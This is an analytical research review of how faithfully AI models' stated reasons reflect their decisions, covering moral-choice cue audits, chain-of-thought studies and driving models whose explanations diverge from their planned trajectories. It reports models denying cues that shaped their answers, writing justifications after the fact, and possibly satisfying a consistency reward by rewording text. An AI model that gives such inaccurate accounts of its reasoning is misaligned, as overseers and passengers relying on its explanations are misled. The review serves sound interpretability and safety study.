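The researchers trained GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini on 50 choices by each decision-maker, without showing them the weights. They then had the models make new choices and used logistic regression to estimate the weights from those choices. The estimates correlated with the intended weights at 0.84 for GPT-4o and 0.87 for GPT-4o-mini, so the training had worked. In separate conversations, the models reported how heavily they would weigh each attribute, without first making a choice from which they could infer the weights.

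The table shows how closely the reported weights correlated with the weights that guided the choices.

| Reports compared with actual weights | GPT-4o | GPT-4o-mini |
|---|---|---|
| Random weights, reports from the original models | 0.10 | −0.01 |
| Random weights, after training on choices | 0.54 | 0.50 |
| Random weights, after further training on reporting | 0.74 | 0.75 |
| Models' own weights, before training on reporting | 0.46 | 0.40 |
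| Models' own weights, after training on reporting | 0.71 | 0.70 |

The original models had never seen the choices, so their reports show how well a model can do by guessing. The trained models did much better, but their reports had a correlation of 0.54 with the actual weights, which accounts for only about 29% of the variation. The researchers then trained each model further on the correct weights for half of the decision-makers and tested it on the other half. After this training, the reports accounted for about 55% of the variation.

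The last two rows come from 100 new decision-makers for whom the models had learned no preferences, so the choices reflected the models' assumptions about, for example, which cereal Jean Valjean would like. Training on reporting helped here too, but these results are weaker evidence of self-knowledge because common sense could produce both the choice and the report. A model that assumes people like cheap cereal will choose the cheaper box and report that price matters, even if it has no access to how it decides.

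People are not perfectly accurate about how much weight they give each factor in a decision either. Plunkett and colleagues cite *Telling more than we can know* (1977), by the psychologists Richard Nisbett and Timothy Wilson, as an example of research that found people's reports less accurate than some later studies did. The highest correlation they know of between people's reported and actual weights is about 0.80. The trained models came close to that, but the people and the models did different tasks, and 0.80 is not a typical result for people.

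The researchers do not claim that the models introspected. Learning to give attributes certain weights when choosing may also have taught the models to say they use those weights. The experiments cover only choices between options with a few measurable attributes, and both models are from 2024.

A merge resembles such a choice in some ways, so a researcher could ask a model to rate how heavily it weighs each factor and compare the ratings with the regression coefficients. Comparing rain with a slippery road would be a better test than asking about rain alone. Anyone can guess that rain favours waiting, but common sense would not predict that rain has a much larger coefficient than a slippery road in the merging scene.

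### Cues that push in both directions

An inserted hint usually pushes a model towards one answer, and this can hide how the model responds to pressure. Blandfort, Karayil and colleagues (2026), in *Direction-Flipped Influence Audits Reveal Hidden Structure in Moral Choices of LLMs*, asked each question without a cue, with a cue favouring option A, and with the same cue favouring option B. The effect of a cue favouring option d is

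Δ = f(d with the cue) − f(d without it),

where f is the share of answers that choose d. A negative Δ means the cue backfired.

In one case, GPT-5.2 had to choose between saving a group of young people and a group of old people. Without a cue, it saved the young 57.2% of the time. This rose to 89.6% when the user expressed a preference for saving the young, but it also rose, to 69.9%, when the user preferred saving the old. Δ measures the shift toward the user's preference, so it is +32.4 percentage points for the first cue and −12.7 for the second. If the researchers had tested only the first cue, GPT-5.2 would have appeared to follow the user's wishes.

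They tested seven kinds of cue on five model families, using these life-and-death choices, questions about social stereotypes, and everyday moral dilemmas. The cues moved the choices by 12 to 18 points on average, and repeating the questions without a cue moved them by only 1 to 3. Among the statistically significant effects, 17.7% backfired in the life-and-death choices and 10.5% in the stereotype questions, but almost none did in the everyday dilemmas.

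The researchers then asked GPT-5.2 and DeepSeek V3.2, both without a chain of thought, whether anything in the prompt was meant to influence their choice and whether it had done so. In the conditions where a cue had significantly backfired, 78% of the 5,200 replies identified the cue but denied that it had any effect. This figure mostly reflects GPT-5.2, which gave 5,100 of the replies. DeepSeek acknowledged the effect in 92 of its 100 replies.

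It also overstates how often GPT-5.2 was wrong. A cue that shifts the choices by 12.7 points may have changed as few as 13 answers in 100, and a denial would be true for the other 87. In one published example, GPT-5.2 saved three people instead of two elderly people and said the cue made no difference because it had chosen the larger group. This denial was probably correct, because even without cues GPT-5.2 chose the larger group more than 95% of the time in comparisons by age. A fairer test would compare the share of denials with the share of answers that the cue must have changed.

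GPT-5.2's replies seem less likely to report a cue's effect when the cue backfires. On the stereotype questions, 75% of replies denied the effect after a backfire, compared with 21% when the cue worked as intended. The difference was smaller for the life-and-death choices, at 83% and 69%.

### Mentioned reasons and decisive reasons

In a separate analysis, Blandfort and colleagues had a language model compare the chains of thought with a list of possible reasons. It marked each reason as not mentioned, mentioned but not acted on, or mentioned and acted on, and picked the main one. The six-theme coding of the driving justifications does not distinguish reasons that were acted on from those that were only mentioned. Under the three labels, in "The passenger is late, but the road is slippery, so I will wait", the road surface would count as acted on, urgency as mentioned but not acted on, and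 the gap as not mentioned.

"Acted on" means only that the model claims to base its decision on the reason. The coder was instructed to ignore whether the actual choice was consistent with it. "Not acted on" covers reasons that the model dismisses and reasons that it raises without resolving.

A model can mention a reason much more often than it relies on it. In the everyday dilemmas, DeepSeek V3.2 mentioned duties or rules in about half of its chains of thought, but without a cue they were its main reason in only about 14%.

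Some stated reasons contradicted the model's choice. When models saved the smaller group without a cue, 11.4% of the chains of thought examined gave saving more lives as the main reason. Almost all of these came from DeepSeek, which appeared to confuse the two options. The older PaLM 2 gave similar reasons in Takemoto's crash dilemmas, so a newer model with a chain of thought can still make this mistake.

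The researchers also compared what the model wrote about a cue in its chain of thought with the cue's measured effect. Effects were relatively large when the model wrote that it would follow the cue, and the median effect was zero when it wrote that it rejected the cue. But some cues had strong effects even though the model never mentioned them in its reasoning. Each comparison used only about eight answers with the cue and eight without it, so some of these effects may be due to chance.

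### Reasons before and after the choice

In *Are Language Models Consequentialist or Deontological Moral Reasoners?*, Samway, Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues (2025) gave models 640 dilemmas about a self-driving car with failed brakes, asking them either to reason before choosing or to choose and then explain. Another model sorted the reasons into 16 types. Eight of the types were consequentialist, concerning outcomes such as the number of lives saved, and the other eight were deontological, concerning duties and principles such as equality or obeying the law.

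On average across models, the consequentialist share of reasons exceeded the deontological share by 0.052 when the reasons were written before the choice and by 0.230 when they were written after it. Consequentialist reasons therefore made up about 53% of the total before the choice and 62% after it. The averages show reasoning before the choice favouring duties only in dilemmas about gender and social status, although the abstract describes it as favouring duties without that limit. The shift towards outcomes after the choice appears in all four kinds of dilemma.

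The order also changed the choices. On a scale where 1 means always saving the larger group, models scored 0.792 when they reasoned first and 0.641 when they chose first. They cited outcomes more often when they chose first, even though they saved the larger group less often. Samway and colleagues suggest, without having tested it, that a model choosing immediately relies on associations from training, such as between a person's age and worth, and then constructs a justification based on outcomes.

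Blandfort and colleagues saw a similar effect on choices, where models saved the larger group in 97% of life-and-death conditions with reasoning and 82% without it. If a driving system has to answer immediately, a researcher cannot learn why it decided to wait by asking the same model to reason first, because the reasoning may change the decision.

Reasons that models write before choosing may still be a better guide to their choices than reasons they write afterwards. Samway and colleagues found that the earlier reasons correlated more strongly with how often models saved the larger group. However, this correlation is across models, so it shows that models which often mention certain reasons also tend to make certain choices, but not that a reason affected the choice in any particular dilemma.

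A model can also settle on an answer before it writes the reasons that lead up to it in the text. Young reports that Boppana and colleagues examined models' internal activity in 2026 and found that the models often settled on an answer early in the chain of thought and then kept writing. Young also cites a 2023 study by Lanham and colleagues, in which models could still reach the correct answer even after the researchers cut short, corrupted or paraphrased the chains of thought.

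## Giving a model reasons and watching its decision

A researcher can also add her own reasons to the prompt, instead of editing the ones a model writes, and see whether the model decides differently. Suryana and colleagues built their CARE-Drive test this way. A vision-language model, which takes in images and text and answers in text, has to decide whether a car should overtake a cyclist by crossing a double solid line. The law forbids crossing the line, but staying behind delays the passenger and can make the cyclist uneasy. The case comes from a video of a Tesla that followed a cyclist for a long time although the opposite lane was empty.

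### The tracking condition

CARE-Drive applies the tracking condition, an idea from the philosophy of technology. Under this condition, an automated system's behaviour should respond to the relevant human reasons. In 2018, Filippo Santoni de Sio and Jeroen van den Hoven made it one of the requirements for meaningful human control, a concept that grew out of worries about automated weapons killing without anyone being clearly responsible. For example, if an approaching truck is a good reason not to overtake, a car that meets the condition waits to overtake while the truck is near and may pull out once it has gone.

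The condition is about how a car behaves, so written justifications, however good, are neither necessary nor sufficient to meet it. "Reasons" here means considerations that justify an action, whereas faithfulness concerns what produced it.

In *Reasons and Principles for Automated Vehicle Decisions in Ethically Ambiguous Everyday Scenarios*, Suryana, Calvert and colleagues (2025) interviewed 18 experts on automated vehicles, 12 from universities and six from industry, to find out which reasons are relevant to a vehicle's decisions. They separated what an expert wanted the vehicle to do, such as slowing down near pedestrians, from the expert's reason for it, and sorted the reasons into 13 categories. Ten are safety, efficiency, comfort, fairness, obeying traffic rules, environmental impact, public acceptance, socially appropriate driving, adapting to local culture, and interaction with other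 road users. The other three are constant monitoring of the surroundings, the alertness of driver and system, and handing control back to a driver.

Five of the categories, including environmental impact and acceptance, each come from a single expert, so being on the list doesn't show that a reason is important to many experts.

The experts also watched a video of the cyclist case, with a description that added a passenger on the way to an important meeting. The interviewers asked what would happen next, and some experts also said what the vehicle ought to do. The article identifies six who thought it should overtake and one, a legal specialist, who thought it should follow. CARE-Drive treats overtaking as the correct decision because a "clear majority" of experts recommended it, but this seems to mean six of those seven. Experts used safety to argue for both options. Some said that following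 avoids a risky manoeuvre, and others that holding up traffic creates its own risks.

### Overtaking with and without supplied reasons

In CARE-Drive's calibration stage, three models from OpenAI's GPT-4.1 family received an image from a driving simulator and a list of facts, including the speeds, the lane width and the 10 metres between the car and the cyclist. The car had been following the cyclist for 24 seconds, with nobody behind it and the opposite lane empty. The researchers did not use the newer GPT-5.2 because of access and cost.

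Some prompts also included all 13 reasons as a policy. The policy always put avoiding physical harm first and included principles for weighing the remaining reasons, such as legality and comfort, when they conflicted. Some prompts asked for a chain of thought, and others for a "tree of thought", in which the model considers the benefits and risks of each option before deciding. The table shows how often each model overtook in 30 runs.

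| Prompt | GPT-4.1 | GPT-4.1 mini | GPT-4.1 nano |
|---|---|---|---|
| No supplied reasons | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Reasons | 20 | 15 | 0 |
| Reasons and chain of thought | 30 | 28 | 8 |
| Reasons and tree of thought | 30 | 25 | 11 |

According to the article, the models also never overtook when they had to reason step by step without the supplied reasons. This makes 270 runs without an overtake, so step-by-step reasoning alone does not explain the change. But it strengthened the effect of the supplied reasons, and GPT-4.1 nano overtook only when it had both.

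### Short and long justifications

The researchers kept GPT-4.1 and the supplied reasons but varied the length of the justification. They either set no limit or restricted the model to a few sentences, and the restriction made its text about five times shorter. They also added two scenes. In one, a vehicle approaching in the opposite lane was 8.5 seconds from a collision. In the other, the opposite lane was empty but a vehicle was following the car. The table shows the share of 30 runs in which GPT-4.1 overtook.

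| Scene | Chain of thought, no limit | Chain of thought, short | Tree of thought, no limit | Tree of thought, short |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Empty road | 50% | 97% | 77% | 97% |
| Oncoming vehicle | 30% | 0% | 93% | 0% |
| Vehicle behind | 17% | 10% | 40% | 3% |

When asked for a few sentences instead of a longer justification, GPT-4.1 overtook more often on the empty road and never overtook when a vehicle was approaching. A rule such as "overtake only if no other vehicle is around" would produce almost exactly the results in the two columns for short justifications.

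Both kinds of step-by-step prompt ask for reasoning before the decision, so limiting the text also limits the reasoning. That could explain the effect, but the instruction to be brief may itself have prompted simpler decisions. The researchers considered asking for the decision alone but rejected the idea because they wanted to see the model's reasoning. As a result, the experiment does not show what GPT-4.1 would decide without being asked to justify itself.

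This is a serious problem for thematic analysis, because a researcher who asks for two sentences to keep the coding manageable may collect justifications for decisions the model would not make under another format. She should at least run the same prompts with different length limits, and without asking for a justification, to check whether the decisions stay the same.

The justifications barely reflect these differences. All 360 include an acknowledgment that crossing the line was illegal, so a legality theme would appear in 100% of the justifications in every cell of the table, while the share of overtaking ranges from 0% to 97%.

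The article gives two different lengths for the justifications in the calibration. According to the methods section, there was no limit, to avoid restricting the model's reasoning, but according to the results section, the justifications were a few sentences long. The results section's version fits the numbers better. In what should be the same scene with the same reasons, GPT-4.1 overtook in 29 of 30 runs with short justifications under either step-by-step prompt. Without a limit, it overtook in only 15 runs with a chain of thought and 23 with a tree of thought. The calibration's perfect score of 30 out of 30 would be very unlikely for a model that overtakes half the time. If the calibration did use short justifications, the supplied reasons have a weaker effect when the model can write freely.

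Suryana and colleagues chose the tree of thought for the rest of the study, partly because GPT-4.1 overtook in 93% of unlimited runs with an oncoming vehicle, which they describe as strong agreement with expert judgement. However, the experts had judged a road with an empty opposite lane, so their judgement doesn't show what the car should do when a vehicle is approaching. A gap of 8.5 seconds may well be safe, but the support for this comes from driving data rather than the interviews. The article cites a study in which human drivers finished such manoeuvres with an average of about 3.3 seconds left.

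The researchers also connected GPT-4.1 to a car in the CARLA driving simulator. They asked for short justifications because these took about four to six seconds, while unlimited answers took 17 to 20. The car overtook on the empty road and stayed behind when a vehicle was approaching. This matches the results for short justifications, but the tree of thought had won the calibration partly because it did the opposite with oncoming traffic.

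### Changing the traffic situation

In the second stage, the researchers kept GPT-4.1, the tree of thought, the supplied reasons and the scene with an oncoming vehicle. They varied the time to collision (five values from 1.7 to 8.5 seconds), whether a vehicle was behind, whether the passenger was in a hurry, how long the car had followed the cyclist (12, 18 or 24 seconds), and the length of the justification. With 30 runs for each of the 120 combinations, this comes to 3,600 decisions. A logistic regression gave

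logit(p) = −1.953 + 3.015T + 1.330B − 0.872U − 0.049F − 4.184S,

where p is the probability of overtaking. T and F are the time to collision and the following time, each rescaled to run from 0 to 1. B, U and S equal 1 for a vehicle behind, a hurried passenger and a short justification, and 0 otherwise.

In the starting case, the oncoming vehicle is 1.7 seconds from a collision, nobody is behind, the passenger has time, the car has followed for 12 seconds, and the justification has no limit. The table shows the predicted probability of overtaking after one change to this case.

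| Change | Coefficient | Predicted probability |
|---|---|---|
| None (starting case) | – | 12.4% |
| 8.5 seconds to collision | +3.015 | 74.3% |
| Vehicle behind | +1.330 | 34.9% |
| Passenger in a hurry | −0.872 | 5.6% |
| 24 seconds behind the cyclist | −0.049 | 11.9% |
| Short justification | −4.184 | 0.2% |

The length of the justification has a larger coefficient than anything in the traffic. Even with 8.5 seconds to collision, asking for a few sentences lowers the predicted probability from 74.3% to

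Λ(−1.953 + 3.015 − 4.184) ≈ 4.2%.

Among the traffic factors, time to collision matters most, as it should. The image stayed the same while the stated time changed, so the model was responding to the text rather than the image.

The predicted probabilities are less reliable than the directions of the effects. In the runs, GPT-4.1 almost never overtook with 1.7 seconds to collision, but the regression predicts a 12.4% chance of overtaking, or 34.9% with a vehicle behind. With longer following times, overtaking levelled off or fell at the longest times to collision. A regression with one coefficient for time to collision can't reproduce a curve that rises and then falls. The regression also applies the same coefficient to short and unlimited justifications, although the model hardly ever overtook in the short condition, so the traffic could make little difference there.

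A vehicle behind had opposite effects in the two stages. With an oncoming vehicle, it made overtaking more likely, which Suryana and colleagues interpret as a response to social pressure. With an empty opposite lane, it reduced overtaking from 77% to 40% when the model could write freely, and from 97% to 3% when it could not. Social pressure should matter at least as much when the opposite lane is empty, and Suryana and colleagues do not explain the reversal.

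Following time had no significant effect (p = 0.702). According to the researchers, cyclists become uncomfortable after being followed for 10 seconds. All three following times were longer than that, so the result doesn't show that the model ignores the cyclist's comfort. Comparing three seconds with 24 seconds would have been a better test.

### Why urgency had opposite effects

A hurried passenger made GPT-4.1 less likely to overtake the cyclist, whereas urgency made the models in Bao and colleagues' cyclist scene more assertive. Urgency has a negative coefficient in both regressions, but the first predicts overtaking and the second predicts caution. The studies also differ in many other ways.

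| | Bao and colleagues | CARE-Drive, second stage |
|---|---|---|
| Models | GPT-4o, DeepSeek-V3, Llama 3.1 405B | GPT-4.1 |
| Input | Text | Image and text |
| Options | Overtake, edge closer, stay behind | Overtake, stay behind |
| Urgency | None, late for work, medical emergency | None, in a hurry |
| Oncoming vehicle | Not among the factors | Always present |
| Double solid line | Not among the factors | Always present |
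| Supplied reasons | None | 13, with avoiding harm first |
| Reasoning before the decision | Not requested | Tree of thought |

One possible explanation is the medical emergency, which many people would accept as a reason to drive assertively, unlike being late for work. Bao and colleagues used a single coefficient for all three levels, so their estimate could come largely from the trips to hospital. Their data are public, so anyone could drop the emergency cases and check whether ordinary lateness also made the models more assertive.

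The supplied policy may also matter. If the prompt puts avoiding harm above everything else, a passenger's hurry may read like a temptation that a responsible driver should resist, especially when overtaking is illegal and another vehicle is approaching. Suryana and colleagues suggest that GPT-4.1 puts safety ahead of efficiency. This could explain why a long wait behind the cyclist had no effect, but a model that only gave efficiency a low priority would ignore the hurry rather than overtake less because of it.

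In the simulated merge, Mohammad and colleagues found that removing the same part of a prompt affected o3 and Gemini 2.5 Pro differently, so another model may not respond to a hurried passenger as GPT-4.1 did.

An experiment could separate these explanations by giving one model all three levels of urgency, with and without the supplied policy, and with and without the solid line. Running each of the 12 combinations 30 times would take only 360 decisions. The experiment should use a scene in which the model sometimes overtakes without the policy. In the calibration scene it never did, so urgency could not have lowered the rate further.

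GPT-4.1 was not obviously wrong about this. In Suryana and colleagues' interviews, the experts mostly mentioned lateness when predicting that an impatient driver would take over the controls. Those who thought the vehicle itself should overtake tended to cite traffic flow, comfort and safety.

### Responsiveness and rationalisation

Suryana and colleagues conclude that the supplied reasons shape the model's preferences "rather than serving as post-hoc rationalisations". In the abstract, they describe the framework as a way to assess whether human reasons causally influence decisions, but in the discussion they say they make no causal claim.

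The disclaimer understates what can be concluded on one point. If two prompts differ only in whether they include the policy, and the model overtakes in none of 30 runs without it and in 20 of 30 with it, then adding the policy caused the difference. It is still unclear which part of the policy caused it, and whether the model responded to the policy as a set of reasons or simply as an instruction.

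The policy does not tell the model to overtake, and the researchers describe it as neutral about the outcome. But it gives absolute priority only to avoiding harm, and makes legality one consideration that others can outweigh. The model always obeyed the solid line when the prompt did not include the policy. A model that follows instructions could overtake because the prompt now permits breaking the rule, without giving any weight to fairness, the environment or the cyclist's comfort.

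The researchers always supplied all 13 reasons together, so they can't tell which ones mattered. They could remove one at a time, or put obeying the law first and check whether the model goes back to staying behind. They could also replace the policy with unrelated text of the same length to test whether a longer prompt alone affects the decision.

The second stage cannot fill this gap, because every prompt in it contained the policy. GPT-4.1 responded to time to collision when it had the policy, but showing that the policy was responsible would require testing the same 120 combinations without it. The researchers also selected the model and prompt that agreed best with the experts, and they acknowledge that the responsiveness they observed may partly depend on this selection.

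CARE-Drive measures how factors influence the model's decisions, but it does not test the model's own justifications. The article checks that the justifications acknowledged the law, but it does not report how often they cite each factor. GPT-4.1 might, for example, overtake because the policy gives the law lower priority, but write that it wanted to spare the cyclist discomfort.

The second stage would be well suited to comparing the factors that the justifications present as reasons with the measured effects. The researchers could code the justifications for these factors and make the comparison separately for short and unlimited answers. Urgency would be especially informative, because if GPT-4.1 often justifies overtaking by saying that the passenger is in a hurry, it is citing a factor that made it less likely to overtake.

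## Stated reasoning and planned motion in driving models

In the cyclist test, GPT-4.1 only chose between overtaking and staying behind. A vision-language-action model also plans a trajectory, a series of positions or speeds for the next few seconds. Researchers can check whether this trajectory matches the model's text, such as "Slow down for the pedestrian", and whether editing the text changes the trajectory.

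### From text to trajectory

NVIDIA's model Alpamayo-R1 takes in camera images and the car's recent motion, then writes a short "chain of causation" that names a driving decision and the things in the scene that led to it. *Alpamayo-R1* (2025) describes a second network, the action expert, which produces the trajectory. This network starts with random values for acceleration and steering over about six seconds and refines them in a few steps, each time using the first network's stored representation of the images, the car's motion and the text. The text can therefore influence the trajectory, but the action expert could also plan from the images and motion alone.

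Other models connect the two outputs differently. AutoVLA writes its text first and then continues with special tokens that stand for movements. ORION's language model passes a planning token to a separate planner. In MindDrive, the language model makes a speed decision, which selects one of several candidate trajectories.

None of these designs guarantees that text and trajectory agree. In supervised fine-tuning, a model learns to imitate recorded examples, each with one text and one trajectory. Training minimises

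loss = −log P(text | scene) − log P(trajectory | scene, text).

If the scene is enough to predict the trajectory, the model can keep this loss low while ignoring the text.

*Commit2Drive* (Zhang, Shum and Breckon, 2026) identifies two further causes. Developers often don't check the texts in the training data against the recorded trajectories, and later reinforcement learning mainly rewards good trajectories. In MindDrive, reinforcement learning trains the part of the model that makes the decision, but the reward depends on how the selected trajectory performs, regardless of what the decision means in words. On recorded frames with an expert's driving for comparison, MindDrive's decision and trajectory disagreed 66.4% of the time. When they disagreed, the decision was wrong 71% of the time and the trajectory was wrong 13% of the time.

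### Planning without the reasoning

Song, Huai and colleagues (2025), in *More Than Meets the Eye?*, trained models with and without reasoning text to find out how much it contributes. Their data set, DriveMind, contains about 50,000 moments of recorded human driving. Each has camera images, the trajectory the human drove, a chain of thought, and a description of the car's current state, past motion and route. GPT-4.1 wrote the chains of thought after seeing the trajectory, so they explain decisions the driver had already made.

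The researchers fine-tuned Qwen2.5-VL, a 7-billion-parameter model, on versions of the data with different parts missing. The table shows scores out of 100 for three-second plans. The open-loop score compares the plan with the human driver's trajectory. For the closed-loop score, a simulator carries out the plan, but other road users do not react to it.

| Version of the model | Open loop | Closed loop |
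|---|---|---|
| Complete | 92.56 | 92.38 |
| No reasoning | 92.58 | 92.60 |
| No reasoning or images | 92.92 | 92.54 |
| No past motion | 82.82 | 87.93 |
| No past motion or current state | 57.70 | 81.32 |
| No past motion, current state or route | 54.56 | 79.19 |

Removing the reasoning made almost no difference. Removing the information about the car's motion and route lowered the score by 38 points in the open-loop test and 13 in the closed-loop test, and most of the drop came from removing the motion information.

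The model without images did as well as the others, scoring 92.92, presumably because a car's motion over the next three seconds usually continues its motion over the last few. Such a high score without images leaves little room for a good explanation to help, which limits what the scores can show about reasoning. The main results also include no model that lacks both the reasoning and the motion information, so they don't show whether the reasoning text becomes useful when the motion information is removed.

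Manalu, Wazir and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring the Reasoning-Action Coupling in Driving Vision-Language-Action Models through Counterfactuals*, object that comparing separately trained models cannot show whether a particular model relies on its own text. Song and colleagues partly answer this with a further experiment, in which they replaced the decision in the complete model's text with an incompatible one from another scene and let the model go on to generate the trajectory. The scores were 92.39 and 92.17, almost the same as before. If the trajectories had followed the false decisions, the scores should have dropped sharply.

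Song and colleagues also examined attention, the weights that determine how strongly a model draws on each earlier token when it produces the next one. For a version with additional reinforcement learning, they calculated

share of a source = attention from the trajectory to that source / attention from the trajectory to all sources.

In the model's final layer, 27.0% of the attention went to the information on motion and route, 19.4% to the reasoning, 1.8% to the images and the rest to other text. The researchers conclude that reasoning and planning are almost entirely disconnected, but 19.4% is not negligible. Each share is also the total attention to all the tokens in a source, so a long text can receive a large share even if each token receives little.

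Attention is weak evidence of what a model's decision depends on. Mayumu, Deng and Mukala (2026) point out in *Is VLA Reasoning Faithful?* that attention shows only a correlation, and that strong attention to a pedestrian does not prove that a model reasons about the pedestrian. A word that receives little attention might still determine whether the model stops or drives on.

Song and colleagues' tests with false information are more convincing. They told the model that the car was also moving sideways at 10% of its speed, while the images stayed the same. For a car travelling at 10 metres per second, following this false information for three seconds would move the end of the trajectory by

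0.1 × 10 × 3 = 3 metres.

On average, the trajectories moved more than twice as far as such a calculation predicts. The researchers also mirrored the car's past sideways motion. In every output they inspected, the text still argued for the correct direction, such as a left turn, but the trajectory went the other way.

### The say-do gap

Zhang and colleagues measure such contradictions frame by frame. Their say-do gap is the share of frames at which the stated decision differs from the planned trajectory:

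SD = (1/N) Σ 1[Φ(aₜ) ≠ dₜ].

N is the number of frames, dₜ is the stated decision at frame t, and aₜ is the planned trajectory. Φ is a fixed rule that converts a trajectory into a decision, and the bracket equals 1 if the two decisions differ and 0 if they match. The rule labels a plan "stop" if its final speed is below 0.5 metres per second. Otherwise, a change in speed of more than 1 metre per second counts as slowing down or accelerating, and a smaller change counts as keeping speed. For example, if a car is travelling at 8 metres per second and the stated decision is to keep speed, a plan that ends at 8.9 matches but one that ends at 9.2 does not.

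In the driving simulator, MindDrive's stated speed decision differed from its plan on 83.5% of frames. The figure falls to 19.8% when the researchers score only whether the car yields, counting stopping and slowing down as the same decision. Most of the disagreements were therefore probably between keeping speed and accelerating, or between slowing down and stopping. Some may also come from how the researchers mapped MindDrive's own speed vocabulary to their four decisions. For example, "maintain a moderate speed" could mean either driving at a moderate speed or keeping the current speed.

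The lower figure can still leave out dangerous contradictions. In five frames of one simulated drive, MindDrive's stated reasoning was to maintain a slow or moderate speed, but its planned motion was to accelerate. The car hit a pedestrian 0.4 seconds after the last of these frames. Neither maintaining speed nor accelerating counts as yielding, so the yielding score would presumably treat all five frames as agreement.

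MindDrive's decisions could hardly control its motion because its candidate trajectories were so similar. On 86% of the frames examined, all seven candidates corresponded to the same decision out of a possible four, and pairs of candidates ended only 0.51 metres apart on average.

### Training the trajectory to follow the decision

Zhang and colleagues built Commit2Drive to try to close this gap. Its language model outputs a manoeuvre and a target, such as slowing down to 4 metres per second. A lookup table turns this decision into a numerical code for the planner. The planner comes from MindDrive, and Zhang and colleagues trained it further to follow the code.

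Most of the improvement comes from counterfactual training data. For every decision the expert did not take, a program creates a trajectory that follows the expert's path at a different speed. For example, a scene in which the expert slowed down also gets a trajectory for keeping speed. The program discards alternatives that would cause a collision or break a traffic rule, such as running a red light. The planner is therefore trained on the same scene with several correct trajectories, and only the decision determines which one it should produce.

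The researchers also added consistency losses, which are penalties during training. They require the motion encoded for a decision to match a trajectory that carries it out, and they require the rule Φ to read the intended decision from both the encoded motion and the final trajectory. A further penalty applies when the trajectory misses the stated target. To keep plans away from the borderline between two decisions, part of the loss is

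penalty = max(0, 0.3 − ρ),

where ρ is how far inside the boundary the plan lies, in metres per second. A plan to accelerate that gains 1.1 metres per second is only 0.1 above the minimum, so it still receives a penalty of 0.2.

Commit2Drive's say-do gap of 1.8% was measured on a subset of ten routes, while MindDrive's figure seems to come from all 220 routes in the benchmark. The researchers got better evidence by forcing a different decision on each model. Commit2Drive's trajectory followed the forced decision on at least 99% of frames, compared with 27% to 30% for MindDrive.

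The researchers tested which parts of the design mattered by removing them one at a time from a version with a gap of 2.0%. The gap rose to 25.0% without the counterfactual data, 15.0% without the lookup table and 8.0% without the consistency losses.

Even so, the car's motion differed from the stated decision on 52.4% of frames. The model makes a new plan at every step, so the car carries out only the beginning of each one. For example, the first decision might be to slow down, with a plan to go from 8 to 5 metres per second over three seconds. If the road clears half a second later, the next decision might be to keep the current speed. Each plan matches its own decision, but the car barely slows down, which contradicts the first decision. The losses do not prevent this mismatch because they compare each decision only with the plan made at the same step.

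Some of these mismatches are sensible responses to a changing road, but a passenger who reads the decisions as a forecast would find them wrong about half the time. SimLingo, another driving model, had a much larger say-do gap of 49.3%, but its stated decisions were a better forecast, differing from its executed motion on only 21.0% of frames.

During reinforcement learning, NVIDIA directly rewards Alpamayo-R1 for planning motion that agrees with its stated reasoning. A program converts the planned trajectory into simple actions such as "gentle decelerate" or "steer left" and compares them with the behaviour described in the text. The reward is 1 if they match in both speed and steering, and 0 otherwise, including when the program cannot interpret the text. The table shows results for a small version of the model with 0.5 billion parameters.

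| Training | Reasoning grade (0 to 5) | Consistency | Average trajectory error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Imitation only | 3.1 | 0.62 | 2.12 m |
| Reward for reasoning | 4.5 | 0.53 | 2.19 m |
| Rewards for reasoning and consistency | 4.5 | 0.85 | 1.92 m |
| Rewards for reasoning, consistency and safety | 4.4 | 0.83 | 1.94 m |

Another model graded the reasoning by comparing each text with a reference explanation. Rewarding only high grades improved the texts but made them describe the planned motion less accurately. Anyone who judged the driving model by its explanations alone would therefore have preferred the less consistent version.

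The consistency reward fixed this, but the model can earn the reward by changing either the trajectory or the text. It can therefore plan as before and adjust its text to fit.

### Two audits

Mayumu and colleagues audited the released Alpamayo-R1 by running it three times on each of 100 recorded scenes. According to Manalu and colleagues, this version had only supervised fine-tuning, so the audit does not test the effect of the consistency reward.

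The audit's main result is a fidelity of 42.5%, the average of two scores. One of them, 49.6%, covers stated actions. The other, 35.3%, covers the objects that the text mentions:

object score = objects mentioned and present / objects mentioned or relevant.

A text that mentions only the vehicle ahead scores 1/3 if the audit also counts a pedestrian and a car in the next lane as relevant. The audit counts a pedestrian as relevant within 30 metres ahead of or behind the car and 15 metres to either side, which could include someone on the pavement behind the car. NVIDIA's training texts name only things that directly affect the decision, so a low score is partly what the developers intended. Many of the 94 "missed pedestrians" may not have mattered to the car's motion. When a text mentioned a vehicle ahead, there was one in 98.1% of cases.

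More worrying, the planned trajectory continued in 37.9% of the cases where the text announced a stop. Consistency between text and trajectory averaged 48.3% across all runs, and 53.3% of runs scored low. These overall figures are hard to reconcile with the rest of the article, which lists only 78 mismatches, because 53.3% of 300 runs is 160. Some runs may have scored low because their text contained no action that the program could check.

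Mayumu and colleagues also blurred the front camera images and covered a tenth of their area. In 221 of 265 usable runs, both the text and the trajectory changed, which the audit counts as faithful. In 38 runs, the trajectory changed but the text did not. *Lost in Fog* (Priyadershi and Frtunikj, 2026) proposes using the consistency of a model's reasoning as an indicator of safe planning, but a monitor that checks only the text would miss these 38 changes.

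The 221 cases are weak evidence of faithfulness. In 88 of the 100 scenes, changing only the random seed produced different explanations, so the text and trajectory may vary independently. The audit's mathematical definition has a similar problem. Under it, a model is perfectly faithful if the text provides no further information about the trajectory once the scene is known, but a model whose planner ignores the text could meet this condition.

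Manalu and colleagues tested four models by editing their texts and measuring how far the trajectory moved. Since a model may react to any change in wording, they subtracted the movement caused by a paraphrase:

effect of an edit = movement after the edit − movement after a paraphrase.

The cameras were also blanked for comparison. The table gives the average movement in metres. Only the first three columns give movement relative to a paraphrase.

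| Model | Text deleted | Decision rewritten | Decision negated | Cameras blanked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AutoVLA | 0.667 | 0.261 | 0.037 | 2.58 |
| ORION | 0.178 | −0.018 | 0.107 | 2.41 |
| Alpamayo-R1 | 0.219 | 0.483 | 0.101 | 3.24 |
| Alpamayo 1.5 | 0.005 | 0.639 | 0.600 | 3.28 |

Removing the reasoning text affected AutoVLA and ORION more than changing the decision stated in it. By contrast, deleting the text made almost no difference to Alpamayo 1.5, a later version trained with reinforcement learning, but a false decision moved its trajectory by about 0.6 metres. Apparently, the model can plan the same motion without the text but still follow text that contradicts the scene. A test that only removed the text would have suggested that the reasoning has no effect on this model's trajectory.

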